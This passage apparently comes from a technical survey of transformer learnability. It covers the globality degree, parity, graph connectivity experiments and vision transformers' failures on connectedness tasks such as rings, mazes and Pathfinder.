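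The difficulty also depends on every picture being equally likely. Suppose the answer depends on three squares, and every square is white three times out of four. When a relevant square is white, the average answer is 1/4; when it is black, the average is −1/4. An irrelevant square makes no difference to the average. Each relevant square is now individually correlated with the answer, so training can find them one at a time. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) reports that even a one-layer transformer can learn parity from one kind of unbalanced data.

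### The globality degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, turned this idea into a measure that applies to any task. For an input X of n tokens and an answer Y, the globality degree is the smallest k for which the tokens at some k positions, together with the histogram of the whole input, give usable information about Y. The histogram records how often each token occurs, but not where. The information is usable if its mutual information with Y is at least 1/nᶜ for some fixed c, so that it does not shrink too fast as the input grows. Mutual information is 0 when two things are independent and increases as one better predicts the other.

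The definition includes the histogram because a transformer gets it with almost no training. If the vectors that mark position are weak at the start, the first attention layer roughly averages all the tokens, and the average gives the number of each kind. The histogram makes a large difference for parity. If all n squares count, the number of black squares determines the answer, so the degree is 1, the lowest the definition allows. If k hidden squares count and k is at most n/2, the degree is k. If more than half but not all of the squares count, the histogram gives the parity of the whole picture, and the n − k squares that do not count provide the remaining information, so the degree is n − k.

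### Computing the degree for rings

Abbe and colleagues designed the cycle task to have a high degree. The input is a list of edges and two query vertices. Half the time, the graph is a single ring of 2n vertices, with the query vertices n steps apart. Otherwise, it is two rings of n vertices, with one query vertex in each. The network has to decide whether a path joins the query vertices.

Any n − 1 edges have the same distribution in both cases. For n = 4, there are 56 ways to pick three of the eight edges:

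| What the three edges form | One ring of 8 | Two rings of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An unbroken path | 8 | 8 |
| A path of two edges and a separate edge | 32 | 32 |
| Three separate edges | 16 | 16 |

The vertex names are random, so a set of edges gives no information beyond its shape. The query vertices do not help distinguish the graphs, because no path of n − 1 edges joins them in either one. The histogram does not help either, because every vertex has exactly two edges. The globality degree is therefore at least n.

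Even a set of n edges rarely shows whether the graph has one ring or two. It does if the edges form a closed ring, which only 2 sets do in the two-ring graph, or an unbroken path, which only 2n sets do in the one-ring graph. For n = 12, that is 2 or 24 of 2.7 million sets. Other sets give weaker evidence, but the total information still shrinks by nearly a factor of four each time n grows by one.

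### The conjecture and the theorem

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a regular transformer can efficiently learn a task, at least weakly, if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. Weak learning means beating the best blind guess by at least 1/nᶜ. A regular transformer has polynomial size, attention that runs in both directions, and weights and position vectors that start as independent random numbers. The examples must also be "well-behaved", which rules out, for instance, a single input so common that memorising it would help.

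A task can be hard to learn even when its degree is constant. Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), who adapted the measure to image patches in *Chain-of-Sketch*, expect the difficulty of learning to grow like nᵏ/α, where α is how much information the best k patches provide.

Abbe and colleagues proved the negative half of the conjecture for a variant of the cycle task. The task is to tell whether a graph is three rings of length n or one ring of length 3n, and the examples include no other graphs. Each graph has three lanes running through n stages. Three edges connect the lanes at each stage to those at the next in one of six possible orders, and the last stage connects back to the first. The graph is three rings if every lane ends up where it started, and one ring if the lanes have rotated.

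A threshold circuit of fixed depth can solve this variant. If the lanes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each stage sends lane x to either x + b or −x + b modulo 3, for some b. The final position depends only on the sum of the b's, each with a plus or minus sign depending on whether an even or odd number of reversals follow it. Computing this sum is a matter of counting, which threshold gates do well. The TC0 argument of the previous section therefore does not apply, and the theorem is only about learning. It covers regular transformers of any depth and polynomial size.

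The proof has four steps.

1. **No position is special.** The position vectors start as independent random numbers, so the network is exactly as likely to learn the task as to learn a version with the stages in a different order.
2. **Order matters.** Suppose that one stage sends x to x + 1 and another sends x to −x. Lane 0 ends at lane 2 if the first stage comes first, and at lane 1 if it comes second. The original task and a randomly reordered version therefore have almost unrelated answers. Their average squared correlation is at most 8 · 2^(−n/3).
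3. **The gradient is nearly blind.** No single function can correlate well with most of these versions. For a typical version, each gradient is almost the same as it would be if the answers were random.
4. **The differences stay small.** After any polynomial number of training steps, the trained weights have almost the same distribution as weights trained on random answers. The gap is at most a polynomial times 2^(−n/12).

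The theorem assumes that each gradient is an average over all possible examples, with a little noise or rounding, though Abbe and colleagues say that large batches give the same result. The proof depends mostly on the network starting from random weights, and the result does not cover a network that already has useful weights.

### The staircase effect

An easy part of a task can make a harder part learnable. For example, a network might have to learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ from n inputs, each 1 or −1, of which only these three matter. On its own, the last term is a parity on three inputs, and the network isn't told which three. But because of the first term, x₁ alone correlates with the target, and training finds that correlation quickly.

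Early in training, the gradient for a hidden unit's weight on input xⱼ is proportional to the average of the target times xⱼ times the unit's slope, which is how strongly its output responds to a small change in its total input. While the weights are tiny, the slope is the same for every example, and the average stands out only for x₁. Once the weight on x₁ has grown, the slope varies with x₁. The average for x₂ then includes the target times x₁x₂, which is not zero because of the target's x₁x₂ term, so the weight on x₂ grows too. If the unit's response is curved enough, the slope then varies with x₁x₂, and the weight on x₃ grows in the same way. Finding one input at a time takes far less computation than finding all three at once. Researchers call this the staircase effect.

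Revealing part of the answer has a similar effect. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, revealing one of the three bits turns a degree-3 parity into a degree-2 parity, which reduces the number of training examples needed from about n² to about n.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a similar effect for a task much closer to connectivity. The network has to follow one of N items through 2k rearrangements, half of them given in the input and half fixed ones that it has to learn. When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this exactly by the doubling method described earlier. But if training includes only the full task, any statistical-query learner needs a number of queries or examples that grows exponentially with k. When training also includes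 versions with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, gradient descent learns the task from a polynomial number of examples. This works whether the easy examples come first or are mixed in with the hard ones.

Experiments on the cycle task give a similar result. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer with about 10 million weights on rings with n = 7, and after 100,000 steps it still did no better than chance. When they mixed in smaller rings, from n = 2 upwards, the network learned the sizes in order of difficulty and began to improve on n = 7 within 30,000 steps. This is consistent with the conjecture, because the small rings lower the globality degree of the mixture. The degree is a property of a set of training examples rather than of the question itself.

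### How well does the account hold up?

The theorem covers only one family of graphs. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, call the measure particularly promising, but note that the limits it implies remain largely conjectural beyond special cases. They compare the measure with an earlier theory by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin based on sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change a function's answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Hahn and Rofin showed that when sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, the good settings of a transformer's weights are narrow and isolated, so training tends to miss them.

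Both theories predict that the cycle task is hard, but they differ on parity over all n squares, which has the maximum sensitivity, n, and a globality degree of 1. Transformers can represent this parity, since *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes it for inputs of any length.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of transformers with experiments. They did not test the globality conjecture, but several of their results bear on it. They trained a four-layer transformer on parity with inputs of different lengths, and it failed even on its own training data. Only 256 eight-bit inputs exist, yet after training on 65,536 examples of that length, the transformer classified only 49.7% to 59.1% of them correctly. They conclude that the barrier is learning, and that the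 sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining it.

This result counts against the positive half of the conjecture but is not a strict counterexample. The network of Altabaa and colleagues processed the input in one direction only and marked positions with a fixed scheme, so it was not regular in the sense of the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues predict only that some regular transformer can learn full parity, by largely ignoring position and memorising the right answer for each possible count. The count is easy to obtain, but the answer changes each time the count rises by one, and a network has to fit every change. The starting weights also matter. Amiri and colleagues cite a proof that simpler networks may learn full parity easily if every weight starts at 1 or −1.

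Other results fit the conjecture better. The transformers of Altabaa and colleagues learned the parity of a few fixed bits, but for inputs of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. This is expected if the degree is constant and the training needed grows like nᵏ. They also tried a parity in which the input listed the two or three positions that counted, and no network learned it. Its degree is constant too, because a fixed choice of positions matches the listed ones in at least about 1/nᵏ of the examples. A constant degree may therefore not make a function learnable in practice if the examples carry very little information about it.

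Three further limits come from the definition itself.

- **Helpful positions.** Abbe and colleagues expect a regular transformer to fail on the parity of about log n hidden bits. If the position vectors marked the relevant bits from the start, they think that it would probably succeed.
- **Earlier training.** A network trained on other data does not start from random weights. Lotfi and colleagues found that pre-training let a vision transformer learn small versions of an image-based cycle task that it could not learn from scratch, but not larger ones.
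- **Weak learning is only a start.** Suppose that the answer is the colour of the second square if the first is black, and otherwise the parity of many hidden squares. The degree is low, and a network quickly reaches 75% accuracy, but it may never get further.

This happened with connectivity when Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a path leads from one vertex to another. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 directed edges, it reached about 80% accuracy. It had mostly learned to answer "not connected" when no edge left the first query vertex or none entered the second, a rule that alone scores about 82%. On graphs made of rings, which lack this clue, it always answered "connected" and did no better than chance. The low degree of the random graphs had made the shortcut easy to learn, and learning it did not lead to the full solution.

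### Order and globality degree

Minsky and Papert's order and the globality degree both measure how many points must be considered together. Order limits what a perceptron can represent, whatever its weights, while the globality degree is meant to limit what a transformer can learn when training starts from random weights.

| Predicate on n random squares | Order | Globality degree | Sensitivity |
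|---|---|---|---|
| More than half are black | 1 | 1 | about √n |
| Parity of 3 hidden squares | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity of log₂ n hidden squares | log₂ n | log₂ n | log₂ n |
| Parity of half the squares, hidden | n/2 | n/2 | n/2 |
| Parity of all the squares | n | 1 | n |

In the third row, the conjecture predicts failure and the sensitivity theory does not, because log₂ n grows, but much more slowly than n.

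If every picture is equally likely, low order guarantees a low globality degree. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, and that answers and squares are both written as 1 or −1. A perceptron of order k computes a weighted sum p of products of at most k squares, and its answer is the sign of p. The average of the answer times p is therefore the average size of p. No weight can be larger in size than this average, because each weight is the average of p times a product that is always 1 or −1. If p has M products, at least one must then have a correlation of at least 1/M in size with the answer. M is at most about nᵏ, so when k is constant, some group of at most k squares gives usable information.

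A predicate of high order can have a low globality degree, and connectedness is an example. Its order on a grid of a given size is fixed, because a perceptron has to be right about every figure, but its globality degree depends on which figures the training set contains. If the disconnected figures are random scatterings of black squares, five squares are enough to give information about whether a figure is connected, since a black square with four white neighbours never occurs in a connected figure of more than one square. If the figures are single rings and pairs of rings, the degree grows with the length of the rings.

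## What do transformers learn when trained on connectivity in graphs?

Experiments on graphs test connectivity without requiring vision. The network receives the edges directly, as symbols, so it fails only if it cannot work out how they join up. Ye and colleagues, whose simplified transformer triples its range with every layer, also trained networks on this task and found that the choice of training graphs determines whether a network learns to follow edges or learns a shortcut.

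### Chains and cliques

They trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices, with an edge between each pair of vertices with probability 0.08. Each vertex has one token, which starts as a row of 20 zeros and ones that marks the vertex and its neighbours. The network outputs a score for every pair of vertices, positive for "connected", and a graph counts as correct only if every pair is right. Training used a billion graphs, each only once. More than 10⁵⁷ graphs on 20 vertices are possible, so memorizing answers would not have helped with new graphs.

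The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs of the same kind. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, and on graphs made of two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other). Neither extra layers nor an extensive search over training settings helped.

The cliques should be trivial, since each vertex's row already marks every vertex it is connected to, and a network could get every pair right by copying its input. The chains are harder, but their longest path has nine steps, and two layers are enough for that.

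### Why two layers reach nine steps but not ten

The exact limit comes from a simplified design called the disentangled transformer. It has attention but no feed-forward part, and each layer appends its result to a token's vector instead of adding it. With the simplest weights, each token holds a list of vertices known to be connected to it. Token i attends to token k if their lists share a vertex, and then copies k's list.

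Take a path of ten steps, with vertices numbered 0 to 10:

| Stage | List of vertex 0 | How the list grew |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0–1 | Vertex 0 and its neighbour |
| After layer 1 | 0–3 | Vertex 2 has the list 1–3, which also contains vertex 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0–9 | Vertex 6 has the list 3–9, which also contains vertex 3 |

After layer 1, only the lists of vertices 7 to 10 include vertex 10. Of these, vertex 7's list reaches closest to vertex 0, but it runs from 4 to 10 and vertex 0's list runs from 0 to 3, so the two don't overlap. Vertex 0 therefore cannot copy any of these lists in layer 2, and the score for vertices 0 and 10 is zero. In general, if each list reaches r steps, the lists of two vertices can overlap when the vertices are up to 2r steps apart, and copying adds another r steps. Each layer therefore triples the range, and L layers reach exactly 3^L steps.

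Other weights could give vertices 0 and 10 a positive score, but Ye and colleagues proved that such a network makes a mistake elsewhere, assuming no weight is negative. If the network never links vertices from separate pieces, its range cannot exceed 3^L. If it does link two such vertices in some graph, a small set of vertices causes the mistake, at most 12 for two layers. That set can be placed in a new graph beside a separate path of ten steps. The mistake persists because, without negative weights, the rest of the graph cannot cancel it. The argument needs 23 vertices in all when L is 2.

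The trained networks had the same limit, even though training allowed negative weights. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart but not on more distant pairs, and for three-layer networks the limit was 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine steps.

### Following edges and counting neighbours

The failures on chains and cliques come from what the weights compute, not from the limit of nine steps, which those graphs are within. Renaming the vertices never changes which of them are connected, and training soon brought the weights close to a form that treats all names alike. Ye and colleagues proved that weights of this form have two parts. The first compares two lists entry by entry, as in the example, and so follows edges. The second multiplies the lengths of the two lists, regardless of which vertices they contain.

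Multiplying the lengths of two vertices' lists gives a good guess at whether they are connected in the random training graphs. These graphs average about 1.5 neighbours per vertex, so they tend to have one large piece and some small ones, and vertices with many neighbours usually belong to the large piece. In the two cliques, every list starts with ten entries, so every pair scores 100, including pairs from different cliques. In the two chains, any two inner vertices score 9, whether or not they are in the same chain.

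Both parts grow early in training because both raise the scores of easy connected pairs. In a one-layer network trained on graphs of eight vertices, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. Later training depends on the balance of the training examples. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to "connected". Each connected pair strengthens the counting part in proportion to (1 − p)/p, which is about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 9 when p = 0.1. On the same scale, each disconnected pair weakens it by 1, whatever the value of p.

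Following edges cannot raise p for a pair that is farther apart than the network's range. Such pairs keep strengthening the counting part, and when p = 0.1, one of them can outweigh eight disconnected pairs. If the training set contains too many of them, this shortcut survives. Otherwise the disconnected pairs drive it towards zero. The proof assumes that the weights have the two-part form from the start and that each gradient is an average over all random graphs. The experiments did not rely on either assumption, and the weights still settled close to the two-part form.

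### Training only on graphs within range

This account suggests fixing the problem by removing every training graph that contains a connected pair more than 3^L steps apart. When Ye and colleagues did this with the ordinary two-layer transformer, it generalised to two chains of ten vertices and did better on the two cliques. In the one-layer simplified network, the edge-following part grew to nearly 100% of the weights. Leaving a few graphs beyond this range in the training set did no harm. The simplified network made no errors on separate chains as long as the edge-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

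Removing too many graphs also caused failures. A one-layer network has a range of three steps. When its training graphs had no path longer than two steps, it handled only the shortest chains, and when they included paths of four steps, it struggled to learn the algorithm at all. It did best with a limit of three steps. This helps explain why adding layers alone did not fix the original networks' failures. A deeper network needs examples that use its full range, and ordinary random graphs may contain few of them.

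The remedy does not extend the range, but running the same layer more times after training can. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a simplified layer, applied three times in a row, on graphs made of eight separate paths of four vertices. When applied six times, the trained layer was perfect on graphs made of two separate paths of 16 vertices, but it failed with too few or too many repetitions.

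Too many repetitions make separate pieces of a graph look connected. After t repetitions, the output is a uniform background, the same for all pairs, plus a part that depends on the graph. Training sets the strength of the graph part to γ raised to the power (3ᵗ − 1)/2, where γ is slightly below 1 because the network compensates for paths it cannot finish. If 99% of the graph part remains after three repetitions, about 75% remains after six and only 8% after eight, when the background dominates.

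The same formula shows why training with many repetitions is hard. If γ starts at 0.96, the graph part has a strength of about 0.2 after four repetitions. After six, its strength is less than one millionth, so the gradient almost vanishes. In the experiments, networks with up to four repetitions reached the best solution from this starting point, while those with six or eight barely improved with the same amount of computation. When γ started closer to 1, the deeper networks learned too.

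### Searching larger graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues set a related task on directed graphs without cycles in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). The network receives a list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The difficulty can be measured by the lookahead, the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right branch from a wrong one.

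In random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs had low accuracy on larger lookaheads, even ones that occurred in its training data. Saparov and colleagues built a balanced training set, in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple heuristics did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph. When the training examples only had lookaheads up to 12, the network also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

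To learn how the network did this, they changed individual attention weights and vertex names and recorded which changes affected the answer. In most cases the results matched an algorithm in which each vertex keeps a set of the vertices it can reach. At each layer, the vertex attends to one at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own, which can double its range. The disentangled transformer can triple the range because a vertex can attend beyond the edge of its set, to any vertex whose set overlaps its own.

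Six doublings would reach 64 steps, so every example was well within the network's range. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, with 236 million examples per run. But as the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned even the training task fell towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached a poor intermediate solution sooner but were not clearly better at finding the full one. Networks that wrote out the search one step at a time needed fewer layers, but also had more trouble as the graphs grew.

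This failure differs from the one on chains and cliques, where the networks of Ye and colleagues had fitted their training graphs with the wrong rule. Most of these runs did not fit the training graphs at all. The networks in these runs were small, with vectors of 16 numbers for the growing graphs. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether far larger networks, or training that moves from easy graphs to hard ones, would succeed.

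### Learning one graph by heart

A network can also learn connectivity in a single fixed graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to predict, from only the names of two vertices, whether a directed path leads from the first to the second. The transformer had to infer the graph from the answers for other pairs. Roy and Saparov tested it on pairs held out of training.

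On a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, with every edge pointing up or to the right, accuracy approached 100%. On ten separate chains of ten vertices, it was about 80%, and larger networks did no better. Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to geometry. In the grid, one vertex can reach another exactly when the second is at least as far up and at least as far right, so the network only needs to learn two numbers for each vertex. They argue that separate chains cannot be described this simply, because one number per vertex is not enough for two chains.

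But two numbers per vertex are enough for any number of chains. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, one can place A, B and C at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Both numbers increase along each chain, while from any vertex in the first chain to any vertex in the second, the first number increases and the second decreases. Separate chains are therefore two-dimensional grid graphs by Roy and Saparov's definition, but the network did not find such an arrangement.

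The amount of training data, which they also mention, better explains the contrast between grids and chains. The grid of 100 vertices has 2,925 connected ordered pairs, while ten chains with the same total have only 450. When the ten chains have 50 vertices in total, there are 100 such pairs, and accuracy was about 60%. That is worse than always answering no, since at least two thirds of the test pairs were unconnected. With 200 vertices there are 1,900 connected pairs, and accuracy was close to 100%, as it was with 400 and 800 vertices.

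Changing the graph in every example makes the task much harder. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central vertex, and the network has to give the whole path to a named endpoint. In earlier work, transformers given a new graph of this kind in every input failed even when it was small. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had the network memorise the edges of one fixed graph, and it succeeded on very large graphs, including on endpoints whose full paths it had not seen in training. The vectors it learned for the vertices reflected their distances in the graph, so it could find the route almost directly, without chaining edges together, but these vectors are useless for a new graph.

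### A search rule that training provably finds

Ma and Sojoudi, whose construction doubles part of its search range with each layer, also proved that training can find a general search rule. Their network writes out a depth-first search one vertex at a time, moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise going back a step.

Two layers are enough for depth-first search. The two ends of an edge are separate input tokens, and the first layer copies the start of each edge into the token for its end. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to the neighbours of the current vertex and subtracts it for those already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search arrived, so the search goes back there only when no unvisited neighbour is left. On dense graphs of N vertices, the information that attention must deliver to the last token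 grows as N² with one layer and as about N log N with two.

Ma and Sojoudi trained the network on graphs of a single shape, a short chain leading to a vertex with several dead ends, and renamed the vertices at random in each example. The rule it learned works on every directed graph with N vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the network eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs.

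The theorem covers a much easier learning problem than the other experiments do. The first layer is fixed, and training adjusts only which tokens attend to which in the second layer. Choosing each move requires only the current neighbours and the record of visited vertices, and the training data show every move. Deeper networks can be constructed to look ahead, but the theorem does not show that training finds such a construction.

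### From graphs to images

What these results imply for images depends partly on whether the graph changes between examples.

| Study | What the network receives | Does the graph change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The neighbours of every vertex | Yes, a new random graph each time |
| Yang and colleagues | The neighbours of every vertex | Yes, new random graphs or the same paths with new names |
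| Saparov and colleagues | A list of edges, a start and a goal | Yes, a new graph each time |
| Roy and Saparov | The names of two vertices | No, and the network never receives the edges |
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | The name of a vertex | No, the network memorises the edges |
| Ma and Sojoudi | A list of edges and the search so far | Only the names change in training, but the tests use new graphs |

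The success on grid graphs does not carry over to images. Those grids have no missing nodes and never change, whereas the figure in each image is a different selection of squares from the grid. Two squares may be connected in one image and separate in the next, so a fixed vector for each position cannot encode whether two squares are connected.

The effect of the training data probably carries over to pictures. When trained on random graphs, the networks of both Ye and colleagues and Saparov and colleagues learned a simple rule that was right on most of the graphs but not all. Random pictures allow similar rules, such as counting black squares or looking for isolated ones. Ye and colleagues improved their training set by removing long paths, and Saparov and colleagues improved theirs by adding them. These results are consistent, because the original training set of Ye and colleagues included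 paths too long for their network to handle, while the network of Saparov and colleagues could handle long paths but had seen too few of them.

The exact limit of 3^L steps does not transfer to a vision transformer. A winding path through an image of 224 by 224 squares can be about 25,000 squares long, and under this limit ten layers would cover it, since 3¹⁰ is 59,049. But the disentangled transformer has a token for every vertex, and each token's list has a place for every other vertex. This image would need 50,176 tokens of at least 50,176 numbers each, far more than ViT-B/16 has. A ViT must also work out the links inside each patch before it has anything like a list of neighbours.

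Images have one advantage over the graphs in these experiments. Each patch comes with its position, so a network can learn which patches touch and reuse that for every image.

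## Can vision transformers learn connectedness from images?

In controlled experiments, vision transformers have mostly failed to learn connectedness when trained only on images and the correct answers. Several of these failures are due to the training, since networks of the same size solve the same tasks when trained differently. Lotfi and colleagues at Apple ran the experiments closest to Minsky and Papert's question.

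### Rings, strings and mazes

Lotfi and colleagues designed five tasks with yes-or-no answers:

- The cycles task is a drawn version of the one-ring-or-two problem, without query vertices. Dots lie at random places on an invisible circle, and straight lines join them into the rings.
- The strings task has the same structure, but the dots are invisible and the lines are smooth curves. The picture is a tangle of either one or two closed loops.
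- Two maze tasks, one rectangular and one circular, ask whether a blue cell and a red cell lie in the same part of a maze.
- In the pointer task, a handwritten digit selects one row in a grid of photographs of cars and aeroplanes. The network has to decide whether the kind of vehicle in the row's first photograph appears there an odd number of times.

In the cycles and strings tasks, lines can cross without joining, whereas Minsky and Papert would count two crossing rings as one connected figure. These tasks therefore test whether the network can read a graph from a drawing and work out how it is connected. The mazes are closer to Minsky and Papert's question, because maze paths that cross always join.

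The designs block simple shortcuts. Yes and no answers are equally common. Every maze has two separate parts of roughly equal size, whichever answer is right, and the coloured cells are nearly as far apart as the maze allows.

The networks were ViTs of four sizes, with 22 million to 632 million parameters and 12 to 32 layers. Each trained on a million images per task. When trained on the answers alone, none did better than chance on any of the five tasks. In this test, the cycles had 24 dots and the rectangular mazes had 32 by 32 cells.

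A ViT that started from random weights failed even on cycles with 12 dots. The pre-trained ViT mentioned earlier, which learned the 12-dot task but failed as the number of dots grew, had first learned to match photographs with captions through a method called CLIP.

### How much of the picture does the network need?

Lotfi and colleagues explain these failures with the globality degree, counting patches instead of symbols. They leave out the histogram because patches of 16 by 16 pixels usually fit together in only one way, like jigsaw pieces, so a list of all the patches without their positions would reveal the whole picture.

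To compare the tasks, Lotfi and colleagues hid a random share of the patches during both training and testing. Both networks started from the CLIP weights. The network trained on ImageNet still performed well with 90% of the patches hidden, while the one trained on cycles with 12 dots learned nothing once 30% were hidden. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a network needs at least 70% of the patches, on average, to get even minimal information about the rings.

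The masking test supports a weaker conclusion, because it measures how much of the picture a ViT needs to learn the task, which may be much more than is needed to work out the answer. A visible stretch of a straight line points towards the dots at both of its ends, so hiding part of the line removes little information. The circle that carries the dots also passes through only about 50 of the 196 patches. A careful observer could probably reconstruct most of these drawings with 30% of the patches missing.

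In a second, cleaner comparison, Lotfi and colleagues kept the pictures from the pointer task and changed only the question, from whether the first vehicle appears an odd number of times to whether it fills more than half of the row. Each row had four photographs. Under the majority question, the first two photographs already help. If they match, the answer is yes three times out of four, and if they differ, only once in four. Under the parity question, even three photographs leave the odds at 50–50.

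A ViT with 86 million parameters learned the majority question from the answers alone, but no ViT, including the largest, learned the parity question. Both questions depend on all four photographs and require the network to read the digit and recognise the vehicles, so the difference must come from how the information about the answer is spread over the picture. The parity question involves only five cells of the grid, so its globality degree is modest, but a million examples were still not enough.

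### Closed and broken squares

*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper failure. Each picture is an N by N grid of random black and white squares. At its centre is the outline of a large square, drawn in black or white, one grid square thick and N/2 grid squares long on each side. In half of the pictures, one grid square of the outline has the opposite colour, and the network has to tell these pictures from those with a complete outline.

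The tests covered three ResNets and three ViTs, all pretrained on ImageNet. The networks were almost always right on small images, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to about 50% and did not recover at any larger size up to N = 220. Peng and colleagues define the collapse size as the smallest N from which even the best of five training runs stays below 70% accuracy.

| Training pictures of each kind | ResNet-50 | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
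|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 50 | 61 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 149 | 65 | 68 | 69 |
| 40,000 | 209 | 89 | 89 | 68 |

The ViTs' accuracy collapsed earlier than the ResNets', and the largest ViT did no better than the smallest. The ResNets separated complete outlines from pure noise with at least 99.96% accuracy at every size, so noise alone did not cause them to fail.

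Peng and colleagues argue that the task requires a global concept. Flipping one square turns a complete outline into a broken one, and flipping it back restores the outline. They infer from this symmetry that local rules cannot reliably separate the two classes.

This inference is wrong, because a diameter-limited perceptron can do the task perfectly with windows only two squares wide. For a given N, the outline always has the same size and position, so the perceptron can have one feature for each pair of neighbouring squares on the outline, with the value 1 if their colours differ. A complete outline has no pairs that differ, and a broken one has two, because the odd square differs from both of its neighbours. With a weight of −1 on every feature and a threshold of −1, the perceptron accepts exactly the complete outlines.

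The task also doesn't test connectedness in Minsky and Papert's sense, since a ring with one square missing is still in one piece. It is hard because the evidence is rare. At N = 100 the outline has 196 squares, so any particular pair of neighbours on it differs in only about 1% of the broken pictures, and the other 9,804 squares are noise.

The networks could fit the noise instead. Over a wide range of sizes, their accuracy stayed close to 100% on the training pictures but was no better than chance on new ones. More data let them handle larger grids. With eight times as many training pictures, ResNet-50 could handle grids with nearly 12 times as many squares. The failure looks more like a shortage of examples than a fixed limit, although ViT-Base gained nothing from the last doubling of the training data.

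Other closure tasks have been easy. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) tested whether a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights could tell closed contours from open ones. The contours were made of three to nine straight segments and appeared among stray lines, and the network scored 99.95%. The study then used a BagNet, which only adds up evidence from small patches, to map which parts of a picture counted as evidence for a closed or an open contour. A BagNet cannot follow a contour, so its evidence must come from local details. A high score on such a task therefore does not prove that a network traces the line.

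### Pathfinder

An older task, Pathfinder, requires tracing more directly, and results on it have depended a lot on the training method. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced it before vision transformers existed. Each picture contains two long, curving, dashed paths, several shorter ones, and two small circles. The network has to decide whether the circles mark the ends of the same path.

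Convolutional networks with one main layer, trained on 900,000 pictures for each path length, learned paths of six dashes but did no better than chance on paths of nine or 14. Of three ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, only the deepest solved the whole challenge. A recurrent network, which applies a single layer repeatedly, also solved it, with about a thousandth as many parameters. It needed at least four rounds for paths of six dashes, six rounds for nine and eight rounds for 14. These results fit the idea that longer paths need more successive steps, whether from extra layers or from repeating one layer.

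*Long Range Arena* (2020), a set of tests for transformers on long inputs, shrank Pathfinder's pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and presented each one as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, row by row. There are 160,000 training pictures, according to the survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024). A four-layer transformer was right about 71% of the time. On Path-X, a version with 128 by 128 pixels, it did no better than chance.

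Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, repeated these experiments with the same transformer and training pictures. Before training the network on the answers, however, they hid half of the pixels and trained it to fill them in.

| Transformer | Pathfinder, answers only | Pathfinder, with first stage | Path-X, answers only | Path-X, with first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 71.4% | 88.5% | chance | 87.7% |
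| Larger, with a different position encoding | 76.6% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 93.0% |

The gain remained when the networks without the first stage received the same amount of computation. Filling in pixels probably helps because it teaches the network which pixels are neighbours and how a dashed line continues. A yes-or-no answer gives little information about either.

The larger transformer also reached 84.7% on Path-X without the first stage, so the original failure came partly from the size of the network or from how it marked positions. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (Goel, Lim and colleagues, 2026) isolated the second factor by training two versions of a two-layer transformer on 64 by 64 pixel Pathfinder images. In one version, each of the 4,096 pixels had its own position vector, so the network had to learn from examples which pixels lay above one another. In the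 other, each pixel's vector was the sum of one vector for its row and one for its column.

The version with separate vectors scored 81.6% on its training pictures and only 65.6% on new ones, averaged over three runs. With row and column vectors, the scores were 83.1% and 81.8%. Giving the network the layout of the picture almost removed the gap but barely improved its fit to the training pictures. Position encoding therefore explains the poor generalisation but not the remaining errors.

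### Density instead of a path

A network can also score well on a connectedness task by using a different property, such as the density of filled squares in a grid. In percolation, a model from physics, each square is filled at random with some probability. When the density passes a threshold, a connected cluster usually stretches from one side of the grid to the other. Near the threshold, two grids with the same density can differ in whether such a cluster exists.

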